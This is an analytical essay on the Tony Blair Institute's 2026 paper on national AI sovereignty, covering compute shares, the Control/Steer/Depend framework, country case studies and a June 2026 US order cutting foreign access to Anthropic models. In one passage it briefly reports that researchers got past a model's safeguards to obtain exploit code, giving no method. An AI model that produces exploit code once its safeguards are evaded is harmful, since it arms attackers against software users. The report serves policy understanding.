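# The Tony Blair Institute's "Sovereignty in the Age of AI" and the case for managed dependence

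## What does the paper argue, and why does it reject self-sufficiency?

AI sovereignty is a state's ability to decide how people build, use and govern artificial intelligence in its territory. Since 2023, dozens of governments have spent public money on it by buying chips, building data centres and training models in their own languages. Most of them worry that the United States and China hold too much of the technology. The Tony Blair Institute's policy paper *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that most countries cannot own every part of the technology, so they should choose what to control, what to influence, and where to rely on others on negotiated terms.

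The Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, the former British prime minister's policy organisation, advises governments around the world. It published "Sovereignty in the Age of AI" on 19 January 2026. Hilda Barasa, PeiChin Tay, Keegan McBride, Alexander Iosad and Jakob Mökander wrote the paper, with a foreword by Blair. All five have advised governments, according to the institute's press release of the same day, *AI isolationism “would be a mistake”* (2026). They wrote it for political leaders and senior decision-makers, and they thank outside experts, including staff of Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

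Lord Sarfraz, a member of the House of Lords, recalled in PoliticsHome's *Sovereign AI is a distraction*, apparently written in 2024, that the Tony Blair Institute had called for "Sovereign AI capabilities" the previous year. He objected that chips, training data and researchers come from all over the world, and the institute now argues much the same. The institute also surveyed countries' access to computing power in 2023 and again in *State of Compute Access 2024*. Another of its papers, on British AI infrastructure, argued that countries need some computing power at home for critical services such as health care and national security. The 2026 paper agrees, but adds that governments often overstate how much domestic computing power they need.

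### The AI stack and who holds it

The authors divide the technology into seven layers, which they call the AI stack.

- Compute is the processing power that trains models and then runs them. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, and Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).
- Energy keeps the data centres running. No country dominates it, though the authors think Norway, France, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia start well ahead.
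- Data is the material models learn from, and here one language dominates. English makes up nearly half of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and Arabic less than 1%.
- Models are the trained systems. The authors expect most countries to go on depending on the US or China for frontier models, the most capable ones of their day.
- Applications are the software through which a hospital or a tax office puts a model to use. The paper names no leader, and suggests that countries with strong health systems, banks or manufacturers can build products that others will struggle to copy.
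- Talent is the people who build, run and check all this. The US has drawn many of them in, but Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, cite Stanford figures showing that the number of AI researchers and developers moving there has fallen 89% since 2017.
- Governance covers laws, standards and regulators. The European Union has weight here, and so does Washington, whose export controls help decide who gets the best chips.

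Other researchers divide the stack differently. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cites a common description of it as a "five-layer cake" of energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) of Cambridge count 14 layers and 137 elements. Self-sufficiency looks less plausible with a finer count, because broad layers hide the materials, chip packaging and networking hardware that national strategies tend to leave out. Liu and Turobov also separate where a firm has its headquarters from where the work happens. Companies based in Switzerland hold nine positions in the supply chain, but production in Switzerland accounts for only one. Vietnam's companies hold one position, while the country hosts production for four. Liu and Turobov stress that neither headquarters nor local production is enough to give a government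 control.

According to the paper, the US hosts around 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15%, and all other countries roughly 10%. Only 32 countries have AI data centres, a count the institute took from a June 2025 *New York Times* article, so about 160 depend on facilities abroad.

The percentages come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, and they are less certain than the institute suggests. Epoch calculated them in May 2025 from 417 clusters of AI chips. Its dataset covered only 10–20% of the world's AI compute and almost none of the custom chips that Amazon, Microsoft and Meta design. Epoch warned that a country's true share could easily differ by five points or more. The underlying study, Pilz and colleagues' *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), gives the 75% as a share of "our dataset", a qualification the institute dropped. The often-repeated claim that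 the two countries hold 90% of AI compute also comes from Epoch. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index kept by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, takes it from Epoch, and Woodward and Rogoyski take it from CNAS, so the three citations rest on one piece of evidence.

In October 2026 Epoch AI published better numbers based on customs records, which work well for this purpose because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 in the US and about 10% in China. The rest of the world has the remaining 18% or so, nearly twice the institute's figure, but the two methods differ too much for the gap to show a trend. In the first half of 2026 alone, the American share of new compute was 78%, as 何 (2026) reported from Taipei in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*.

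Compute can also be measured by who owns the chips or who can use them, rather than by where they are. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts the compute Chinese firms can use, including rented cloud capacity and smuggled chips, and puts it at about an eighth of the world total. The institute's broad picture holds on each of these measures.

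### From cost to agency

"Sovereignty in the Age of AI" begins its case against self-sufficiency with cost, stating that a state-of-the-art language model takes billions of dollars in compute, data and engineering talent. Its example is Colossus 2, a supercomputer built by Elon Musk's company xAI, whose chips alone probably cost more than the $6 billion that xAI raised in one funding round in 2024.

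"Billions" still slightly overstates the cost of a single training programme. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the 2026 class of frontier models costs hundreds of millions of dollars each, rising to between one and three billion by late 2027. But a country also needs hardware to train on. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs three to five billion dollars and draws 130 to 180 megawatts, and a one-gigawatt data centre costs nearly forty billion. Some of these estimates come from consultancies and are accurate only to an order of magnitude. The growth rate matters more. The hardware and energy cost of a frontier model's final training run has multiplied by about 3.5 every year since 2020, so a state that pays once will stay at the frontier for only about a year.

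Few states spend close to that much. The CNAS index tracks government-backed projects outside the US and China, and ten countries account for roughly 90% of the investment it records. The UAE and Japan alone make up nearly two-thirds. Outside the top ten, a country's disclosed total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars, perhaps a tenth of the price of one frontier cluster.

The index also measures foreign involvement in these "sovereign" projects. In the first edition, of April 2026, about 70% of them had at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partnerships involved an American company. By the August update, which covers 184 projects, the share with a foreign partner had fallen to about 63%, and roughly half of the projects added since January disclosed no foreign partner. This turn towards independence is probably smaller than it looks. The methodology in CNAS's *Sovereign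 AI Index* (2026) counts as a partner any company whose chips, cloud service or base model a project depends on, with or without a formal agreement. A data centre with no disclosed partner still runs on chips that, outside China, are very likely American designs made in Taiwan.

The cost premise has a limit, though, because high costs stop most states from keeping up with the leaders but not from having a working model of their own. Better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 would cost single-digit millions in 2026. Governments have noticed, and about 40% of the model projects in CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) start from scratch instead of adapting a foreign model. All of them lag far behind the frontier, but some are still useful. For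 example, the Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a model trained in Switzerland, to translate confidential documents, and it translates them better than Meta's Llama Scout does.

The next obstacle affects even rich states, because the AI supply chain crosses borders however much they spend. One country designs the chips, another makes them, and cloud services and engineers move among others. This is the best-supported step in the argument. The UAE has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024, but it still relies on American chips. The US itself relies on chips and chipmaking equipment produced overseas. China has the strongest reasons to become self-sufficient, but Epoch AI expects Huawei, its main chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

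The paper argues against full self-sufficiency, but CNAS found that almost no government is attempting it. Forty per cent of the countries in its index back a single project, and only a handful, among them India, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, have operational programmes in compute, models and data together. Blair writes that leaders' instinctive response is often "to try to do everything at home", but that position appears mostly in speeches. The current disagreement is over how much partial capacity to build, and showing that no country can build the whole stack does little to settle that.

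The third premise is that going without the best systems weakens a state. Blair argues that countries that cannot use frontier AI will be less able to defend themselves, grow or run public services. The paper mostly asserts this, and it tends to conflate using no AI with using second-best AI. Using none would obviously hurt a country, but the harm from using second-best AI depends on the task. Woodward and Rogoyski give the clearest evidence that second-best AI can be a disadvantage, from a test that British and American government institutes published in July 2026. On a simulated corporate network that took 32 steps to break into, the best open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) got to step 17 on average, while the leading American models got to 28.5. A country that defends itself with weaker models has a problem if its attackers have stronger ones. Yet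 much everyday defensive work, such as sorting through logs or deciding which software to patch first, does not need a frontier model.

"Sovereignty in the Age of AI" also recommends that governments adapt open-weight models, arguing that these are rapidly closing the gap with the best closed models. This is in some tension with its case against self-sufficiency, because the smaller the gap, the less a state gives up by running its own models.

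*Sovereignty in the Age of AI* concludes from these premises that sovereignty should mean "agency and choice", the ability to make deliberate decisions about AI within a system nobody fully controls. This conclusion is partly a choice of definition. *Programmable Sovereignty*, a paper from the Portulans Institute, describes a "hard-sovereignty" school that equates sovereignty with owning the stack. That school accepts the same facts and concludes that almost no state outside the US and China can be sovereign in AI. The Tony Blair Institute takes that result as a reason to reject the definition. That may be sensible, since an aim that nearly every state must fail is a poor guide to policy, but changing the definition does not make any state less exposed.

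### The trilemma

"Sovereignty in the Age of AI" says in its executive summary that governments face a "persistent trilemma" between control (building capability at home), access to frontier capability through global systems, and coherence across their regulatory, industrial, fiscal and diplomatic policies. It argues that no state can maximise all three at once.

To support this claim, the institute would need a mechanism like the one behind the best-known trilemma in economics. A country can have any two of a fixed exchange rate, free movement of capital and its own interest-rate policy, but not all three, because capital would flow wherever rates were higher and break the peg. The institute offers no such mechanism. Its chapter on trade-offs finds a different set of tensions at each layer of the stack, and none includes coherence. For compute, the tension is between autonomy, capability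 and cost; for data, it is between representation, openness and sovereignty; and for talent, it is between speed, depth and retention.

"Sovereignty in the Age of AI" supports a trade-off between control and capability, with cost determining how steep it is, but it only asserts the trilemma, in which coherence is a third good that the state must trade away. The UAE could be offered as evidence for the trilemma. It got access to frontier American compute by accepting export controls and limits on its work with China, and a government that does this while also pursuing independence will find that its foreign and industrial policies conflict. But coherence in this example is a measure of how well a government handles the conflict between control and access, not a third good. The paper itself seems to treat coherence this way when it praises the "depth and coherence" of France's approach, which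 it describes as combining domestic computing with access to foreign technology.

### What the argument leaves open

If all the premises hold, most states will depend on foreign suppliers for much of their AI. It does not follow that they can do so safely, because a country that cannot build the technology may also be unable to secure a supply from others, which would leave it exposed.

The institute's remedies include multi-year access agreements with clauses against interruption, more than one supplier, and enough domestic computing power to keep critical services running. Brookings (2026) recommends much the same under the name "managed interdependence". The agreements protect a state only if they survive an order from the supplier's own government, and a second supplier helps only if whatever stopped the first can't stop it too. That second condition is hard to meet because, as Lawfare's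 *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) points out, advanced chips, frontier models and cloud infrastructure come from the US or stay under American control even in data centres built abroad. A state that buys from two American vendors may therefore lose both to the same US decision.

Woodward and Rogoyski agree with the institute that nearly no country can be self-sufficient in frontier AI, but they are much less comfortable with the resulting dependence. Writing after the US order of June 2026 that led Anthropic to withdraw two leading models worldwide, they treat access as a privilege that the producing state can revoke within days. Like the institute, they recommend negotiated guarantees, but alongside a fallback that a country can run itself.

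So the case for managed dependence also has to show that a state can arrange its reliance on others so that a supplier, or the supplier's government, either cannot cut the state off or would lose too much by trying. The argument against self-sufficiency does not show this. The support has to come from what a government controls, steers or depends on at each layer, and from what it can offer or withhold in return.

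## How does the Control, Steer, Depend framework work?

The Tony Blair Institute describes three postures a government can take in AI: Control, Steer and Depend. A government can take a different posture at each layer of the AI stack, so it might control its data, steer the market for applications and depend on others for chips. "Sovereignty in the Age of AI" says that the postures are not a ranking, and that a government that depends on foreign suppliers at more layers is not automatically less sovereign than one that depends on them at fewer.

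### The three postures

A government controls part of the stack when it has direct ownership, legal authority or exclusive operational command over it. The paper's examples are FugakuNEXT, Japan's next national supercomputer, and France's trusted-cloud scheme for sensitive data. Control gives the best protection against outside shocks, but it takes a lot of capital and skilled labour, and a government that tries to control too much ends up with duplicated and isolated systems. The definition is loose, because any one of the three conditions is enough. According to the articles the institute cites, FugakuNEXT is a joint project of Japan's RIKEN laboratory, Fujitsu and Nvidia, so Japan will control the machine while relying on an American company for part of it.

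A government steers when it influences how others build or sell AI without owning the system. It can do so through regulation, procurement, standards and partnerships. "Sovereignty in the Age of AI" says this is often the most practical posture. The paper gives no country as an example when it defines steering, but its account of Brazil fits, since Brazil attaches conditions on reinvestment and local hosting to foreign cloud investment. Steering needs market power and credible institutions, and the paper warns that it becomes symbolic when a state cannot enforce its rules or shape demand. A small country that copied Brazil's conditions could find that suppliers go elsewhere.

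A government depends when it relies on foreign providers for core elements of the stack, which is usually the fastest and cheapest way to get frontier systems. The main danger is lock-in, where a long contract for a critical service makes leaving the provider too expensive.

The institute divides dependence into two kinds. Under maker dependence, a government negotiates to develop systems jointly with its supplier or to receive the supplier's technology. Examples include Brazil's joint AI laboratories with China and India's chip strategy. The Indian government has committed more than $10 billion to bring chip fabrication, assembly and design to India, and it seeks co-production and technology transfer from foreign partners. Under taker dependence, a government adopts a complete foreign system and has little or no ability to modify, audit or govern it.

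*Sovereignty in the Age of AI* gives no test for telling whether a partnership builds local ability or prolongs dependence. A joint laboratory may train researchers who can later work without the foreign partner, or it may leave them as dependent as before. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026), which compares sovereign AI projects with earlier struggles for national control of oil, recommends measuring how much technology is actually transferred. For Brazil and India, the institute reports agreements and budgets, but these do not show what local engineers can now do alone.

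### India, layer by layer

India uses all three postures. Its control is strongest over data and governance. The government runs the India Stack, a set of public digital systems for identity, payments and data sharing, and writes the data-protection rules and technical standards for companies. Foreign companies that want to reach India's population through these systems have to accept Indian terms.

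India's government steers models and applications. It funds developers of Indian-language models, such as Sarvam, and directs public money towards applications in government services. It also steers part of the compute layer by investing alongside Amazon, Microsoft and AMD. But India depends on others for advanced chips and frontier-scale compute. The paper also lists energy as a dependency, apparently because supply is unreliable, but an unreliable grid is a domestic weakness that gives no foreign supplier leverage over India. Talent is a strength, and the institute counts India's engineers among the reasons foreign companies want to work there.

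*Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) agrees that India has a foothold in data but is more critical of how its data and computing programmes fit together. One government tender added 3,850 graphics processors and 1,050 of Google's AI chips to the national pool, yet India does not regularly publish how much of the pool researchers use. It expands its language datasets and its chip pool under separate programmes. Data adds little to India's bargaining power if nobody has the compute to train on it, and listing a posture for each layer does not reveal that problem.

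### Five other countries

The paper's other five cases combine the postures differently. The paper does not list what each country offers its suppliers, so the last column gives the country's strengths as the paper describes them.

| Country | What it controls | Where it depends | What it offers in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Fallback supercomputing, Japanese-language models | Imported energy, frontier systems from allies | Influence over international AI rules, a stable base for companies |
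| UAE | Government data, energy, its own Arabic models | Chips, frontier models | Capital, cheap power, limits on work with China |
| Kenya | Data-protection law, procurement standards | Compute, cloud services, frontier models | Geothermal power |
| France | Public supercomputers, certified clouds, nuclear power | Chips, multinational cloud providers | Low-carbon electricity, regulatory weight in Europe |
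| Brazil | Data rules, renewable power | Chips, cloud services, foundation models | A large market, sites for data centres |

### What became of the flagship projects

Kenya is the clearest test of the framework, because the paper treats one project as the most visible expression of the country's whole strategy. In May 2024 Microsoft and G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, promised $1 billion for a geothermal-powered data centre at Olkaria, in the Rift Valley. The data centre would host a new East African region of Microsoft's cloud, starting at 100 megawatts and growing to one gigawatt.

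The $1 billion Microsoft data centre in Kenya has not been built. According to Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center* (2026), Kenya's Treasury withheld its approval, and by August 2025 it was clear the centre would miss its May 2026 opening. Semafor had reported in September 2025 that the project had stalled. *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, published four months later, calls the project a "landmark" and does not mention the delay.

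President William Ruto blamed a lack of electricity, saying Kenya would have to cut off half the country to run the data centre. The figures in Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft's massive Kenya AI data center* support a weaker claim, since a gigawatt is about a third of Kenya's installed capacity and about two-fifths of its record peak demand. But the first phase needed only a tenth of a gigawatt, or roughly 3% of installed capacity, so a power shortage does not explain why it never started.

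Payment terms better explain why Microsoft and G42's data centre in Kenya faltered. Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s African Data Center Falters on Payment Demands* (2026) reported that the companies wanted the government to pay for a fixed amount of capacity every year, and that talks broke down when Kenya could not guarantee as much as Microsoft asked. Sandy Okoth, an official at Invest Kenya and adviser with the Tony Blair Institute, gave a similar account in allAfrica's *Africa's AI Future Hinges On Smaller, Local Data Centres* (2026). He said the main obstacle was G42's request for state guarantees, which would have made taxpayers liable for a private investment.

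Kenyan officials say talks continue, and Bloomberg's sources thought a smaller version was possible. But Whitehead (2026), in *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead*, still described it in September as Microsoft's most stalled African project. Whitehead also wrote that Microsoft reportedly told staff in October that it was closing its engineering operations in Nairobi. Meanwhile, Oracle has moved closer to opening a Nairobi cloud region in a facility run by the data-centre company iXAfrica, according to Telecompaper's *Oracle discusses Nairobi Region progress with Kenyan government*.

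Kenya showed some agency by turning down terms it found too risky, and Oracle's plan suggests that Kenya has other options. But the paper credits Kenya with shaping the terms on which foreign capacity arrives, and none has arrived at Olkaria.

The UAE has done better. It signed an AI agreement with Washington in May 2025, and the first chips under it arrived a year later, according to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*. In July 2026 the US went further, allowing UAE government agencies and a list of approved companies to receive advanced AI chips without a licence, under the rule in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). The list includes the Emirati companies G42 and Core42, along with Amazon, Apple and xAI, according to Freifeld's *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (2026).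 The UAE gave much in return, including support for US military operations, a commitment to stop the diversion of American technology, and a promise to match its AI investments at home with investments in American AI infrastructure, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026).

The rule also requires G42 and Core42 to become US companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again to keep their status. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that the rule does not define what becoming a US company means. Emirati companies outside the list still need licences, and the government's approval does not cover the corporations it owns. The UAE's experience supports the paper's claim that a state can bargain for access. It fits poorly with the claim that the UAE is anchoring frontier capability within its jurisdiction,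 because its two leading AI companies must become US companies or reapply to Washington to stay on the list.

France's flagship project is a campus of about 1.4 gigawatts near Paris, which the paper says will keep frontier compute under French jurisdiction. The partners are Bpifrance, the French public investment bank; Mistral, a French model developer; Nvidia; and MGX, an investment company based in the UAE. French law will apply to the site, but the chip designer and some of the capital are foreign. The campus was still a plan when the institute wrote the paper, so it shows what France intends but not yet whether the strategy works.

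The same caution applies to Brazil, where the evidence is largely commitments: $2.7 billion from Microsoft, $1.8 billion from Amazon, and a planned 4.75-gigawatt "AI City". Kenya's project was also a signed commitment backed by a well-known company. Japan's case is firmer because the Fugaku supercomputer and several Japanese-language models already exist, though no crisis has yet tested how well they would replace foreign systems.

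### The seven levers

The institute recommends seven ways for a government to strengthen its position:

1. Secure access to frontier models and compute, and decide which tasks must run at home.
2. Spread the use of AI through companies and public services, because a model creates value only when people use it.
3. Pool national demand and publicise it, so that suppliers and investors see one large customer.
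4. Make interoperability a requirement, so that public bodies can change suppliers.
5. Adapt smaller and open-weight models to local languages and needs.
6. Train the workforce, and hire enough technical specialists into government to judge what it buys.
7. Plan data centres together with the electricity grid.

Interoperability means that systems from different suppliers can work together and replace one another. Suppose a tax office uses a foreign model to answer taxpayers' questions. If its software connects to the model through an open interface and its records are in a common format, the office can switch to another model without rebuilding the whole service. The institute wants procurement contracts to require interoperability and the right to move data and models between clouds. It also wants regulators to guarantee switching rights, and suppliers to train public staff, because an office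 that cannot maintain its own software will find it hard to switch even if its contract allows it. Hilda Barasa and PeiChin Tay of the Tony Blair Institute argue in GovInsider that for smaller economies the ability to switch may matter more than nominal control.

This is among the paper's most practical recommendations, and a government can start on it without building a data centre. But switching still takes work, because a new model will make different mistakes and the tax office has to test the service again. Interoperability also only helps if there is another supplier to switch to.

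When ministries buy computing power separately, each contract is small, requirements conflict, and suppliers have little reason to invest. The institute therefore proposes that governments pool demand by forecasting their needs one, three and five years ahead and buying jointly across public bodies. Neighbouring countries could also form blocs to negotiate lower prices and guaranteed capacity. Lower prices are needed in Africa, where renting an Nvidia H100 chip cost about $13.55 an hour in May 2026, against a world average of $7.32, according to figures in allAfrica.

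This is hard for a small market such as Kenya. The paper's tools for anchoring demand include minimum-use agreements, in which a government promises to buy a certain amount. Microsoft asked Kenya for something close to this, and Kenya could not afford it. Joining with its neighbours might not have been enough either. The same allAfrica article cites an estimate that all of East Africa's working data centres together draw 30 megawatts, less than a third of Olkaria's first phase. Pooling makes existing demand more attractive to suppliers, but someone still has to bear the risk that future demand falls short.

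### What the framework cannot decide

Control, Steer, Depend is a good vocabulary for describing a national strategy. It makes governments consider each layer separately, and it distinguishes owning a technology from having influence over it. It is much less useful for choosing a strategy. The paper offers a matrix of questions and options for every layer, but it declines to prescribe a path and has no rule for deciding, for example, whether the next $100 million should go to domestic chips or to training civil servants. The paper is also inconsistent about whether some postures are better than others. It denies that they form a ladder, yet it praises Kenya for a planned "progression from access to capability to influence" and India for moving from taker to maker dependence.

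The paper also does not measure leverage. It says that France has leverage because of its regulation and India because of its scale, but it does not estimate what a supplier would lose by leaving either country. *Visions of Sovereign AI*, by Brause and Mulani, does assess 12 countries and blocs on autonomy (control over AI capabilities) and resilience (the ability to sustain those capabilities through shocks). Neither is quite the same as leverage, but a country can score badly on both.

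The institute presents all six of its case studies as successful ways of exercising sovereignty. The closest to a taker is India in chips, which the authors describe as already leaving that position. Without a failed case for comparison, a reader cannot tell whether the postures produced the good results or the authors chose countries that were doing well for other reasons. Kenya could have provided that comparison, since the project there had stalled before the paper came out.

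### Sovereignty as a planner's problem

Singh and Sengupta, who work at Accenture but wrote in a personal capacity, published a model in November 2025 that does include a rule for choosing. They imagine a planner who divides a public budget among four pillars: data, compute, model autonomy (control over the models a country uses) and normative alignment (how far AI reflects local languages and values). Each pillar has a score between 0 and 1, and each extra unit of spending raises it by less than the one before. The score for models also rises with the product of the data and compute scores, so chips add little to a country's model autonomy if it has no usable data, and the reverse. The sovereignty index is a weighted average of the four scores:

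$$S = w_D D + w_C C + w_M M + w_N N$$

The weights add up to 1 and reflect a government's priorities. The planner should divide spending so that an extra unit of money would raise the index by the same amount whichever pillar it went to.

The planner also chooses a level of openness, O, from 0 (self-sufficiency) to 1 (full participation in international networks). Openness brings benefits that gradually level off and a risk of dependency that rises steadily. The planner maximises:

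$$W = \alpha S + (1-\alpha)\,g\ln(1+kO) - \lambda p O$$

Here α is the weight on sovereignty as against the benefits of openness, g and k set the size and shape of those benefits, p is the exposure that each unit of openness adds, and λ is the government's sensitivity to risk. The best level of openness is the point where a little more would add as much risk as benefit:

$$O^* = \frac{(1-\alpha)g}{\lambda p} - \frac{1}{k}$$

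If the formula gives a number below 0 or above 1, the planner uses 0 or 1.

In an example with invented numbers, a country scores 0.8 for data, 0.4 for compute, 0.3 for models and 0.5 for norms, which gives a sovereignty index of 0.5 when the weights are equal. If g is 1, k is 4 and λp is 0.8, a government that sets α at 0.4 should choose openness of 0.5, and one that sets it at 0.6 should choose 0.25. If a supply crisis doubles the first government's sensitivity to risk, its best level of openness falls to 0.125.

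Singh and Sengupta conclude that complete self-sufficiency and complete openness are rarely the best choice, and that most countries should aim for managed interdependence, but the formula does not show this. In the illustration, a government that sets α at 0.8 should choose openness of 0, which is self-sufficiency. The best level of openness falls between these extremes only for some parameter values, and nobody has measured the parameters.

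The model's application to India has a similar weakness. Singh and Sengupta set α at about 0.7 and use 1987 estimates that a rupee of public funds really costs between 1.54 and 2.17 rupees. Dividing that cost by α gives a threshold of 2.2 to 3.1, which a programme's return must exceed. But the return is measured in points of sovereignty per rupee and the cost in rupees, so comparing them requires a price for sovereignty, which Singh and Sengupta do not provide.

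Their practical advice is more useful than the threshold because it sets tests a programme can fail, and these are easier to check than anything in Control, Steer, Depend. They suggest that India keep its public AI chips more than 75% busy and tie more than 40% of the booked hours to Indian-language data. They would also approve a foreign partnership only if the added benefit at least matched the added exposure, including the cost of leaving.

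The supplier makes no decisions in this model. Dependence is treated as a loss that rises smoothly with openness. Spending on domestic compute does not reduce that loss in the model, although a working fallback surely makes it safer for a country to be open. A real cut-off would come all at once, and its likelihood would depend partly on what the buyer could withhold in return.

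## Can negotiated access survive an order from the supplier's government?

The Tony Blair Institute recommends multi-year access agreements that would guarantee priority sectors a minimum amount of compute, hold prices steady, and include a non-interruption clause, emergency access and a right to audit. The regional blocs it proposes could also negotiate joint training runs to produce their own open-weight model. The institute expects such agreements to reduce a country's exposure to supply shocks. Five months after the institute published this advice, the US government cut off foreign access to two of the world's most capable models.

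### The order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which both run on the same underlying model. Anthropic made Fable 5, which has strong safeguards, generally available. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners who use it to find and fix weaknesses in software.

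Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring foreign nationals from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone but kept its older models running.

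The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious this was. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, relays the government's side from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, who likened the result to a cyber weapon and said Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested could write the same exploit code, including its own Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

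Access came back in stages. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a second letter on 26 June exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. The partners were all American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was then still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 to partners abroad.

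### What Britain and the EU got

The British government spent the weekend after the order lobbying the White House for an exemption. A source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that American officials indicated they were more likely to relax the ban for everyone than for Britain alone.

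The European Commission said that the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). At the start of June, Anthropic had offered Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the two were negotiating terms for secure access, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. The order ended those negotiations within days. PYMNTS's *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban* reports that Henna Virkkunen, a Commission vice-president, then raised the ban with the Trump administration. At the G7 summit in Evian, President Macron led talks on giving "trusted partners" access to the most advanced models, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026).

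Neither Britain nor the EU won an exemption. Their users got Fable 5 back when Washington lifted the controls for everyone, after Anthropic made changes the US government wanted. The company trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also promised American agencies earlier access to new models, quick warning of serious safeguard failures and a significant amount of compute for testing. No foreign government was party to these commitments, and it is unclear whether allied lobbying sped them up.

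Commercial pressure may have helped more. Rozenshtein notes that a long ban could have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry, which gave Washington a reason to settle quickly. This partly supports the institute's view that dependence is mutual. But the same pressure existed on 12 June and did not prevent the order.

The purpose of the order is also disputed. Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that nobody should read it as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe or any other ally. The evidence mostly supports this, since the ban applied to every foreign country and officials justified it by a security flaw. But that is not very reassuring to a country that depends on the model, because a government acting on security fears is harder to bargain with. A government that wants a concession will restore access once it gets one, and may hold back if it fears retaliation,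 but the dependent country has nothing to concede to a government worried about cyberattacks.

### The contract terms against the order

A non-interruption clause would not have kept Fable 5 running, because a company cannot lawfully promise to disobey its own government. Most suppliers don't even offer the protections they could lawfully promise. According to the law firm Bristows' *Anthropic suspends access to Fable and Mythos models* (2026), standard AI contracts often treat a government order as force majeure, an event that excuses the supplier from performing. The customer usually still has to pay.

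A large customer can negotiate better terms. Bristows suggests proper notice, a duty on the supplier to restore service quickly, the right to leave without penalty, and lower fees if the supplier substitutes a weaker model. The supplier could also take responsibility for obtaining export permits. These terms are useful, but most of them compensate the customer for an interruption rather than prevent it. Notice would have helped little in June, when the order took effect immediately.

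The other terms in the institute's list fare differently:

- **Minimum compute** might have survived, since the order withdrew two models and left the data centres alone. A government could have used its allocation to run an older model.
- **Stable prices** protect a budget, and do nothing for a service that is switched off.
- **Emergency access** to Fable 5 would have required a licence from the Commerce Department, whatever Anthropic had agreed to.
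- **Audit rights** let a government check a model's safety for itself. Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and Britain lost access anyway.

Bargaining as a bloc has a similar weakness if the bloc bargains with the company. The EU is about as large a bloc as any middle power could hope to join, yet The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) points out that it had to negotiate with the government that could switch the model off. This is not a full test, because the EU had no joint purchasing agreement of the kind the institute proposes, but a better price from Anthropic would not have changed Washington's decision.

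A second American supplier would not have offered equally new models either. On the day of the partial exemption, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the US government's request, though its older GPT-5.5 stayed on the market. A second supplier in China would be outside the US government's control, and Woodward and Rogoyski recommend using suppliers from different producing countries where possible. But they warn that the US may demand limits on technology cooperation with China as a condition of access, as it did with the UAE. A state that accepts that condition may have to give up its Chinese supplier.

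A customer might instead hope to overturn the order in court, because its legal basis was weak. Commerce relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence users in listed countries such as China and Russia, but applied the ban to foreigners from every country. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export. According to Mayer Brown, three Commerce advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, had taken the opposite view of remote access to software. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that users send prompts and receive answers but never see the model's weights or code, so it is a stretch to say that Anthropic "released" the technology to them.

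One of Anthropic's customers, a legal-technology company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, when the models had already been off for eleven days. Commerce lifted the controls a week later. Even a legally doubtful order can cut off access before a court rules on it.

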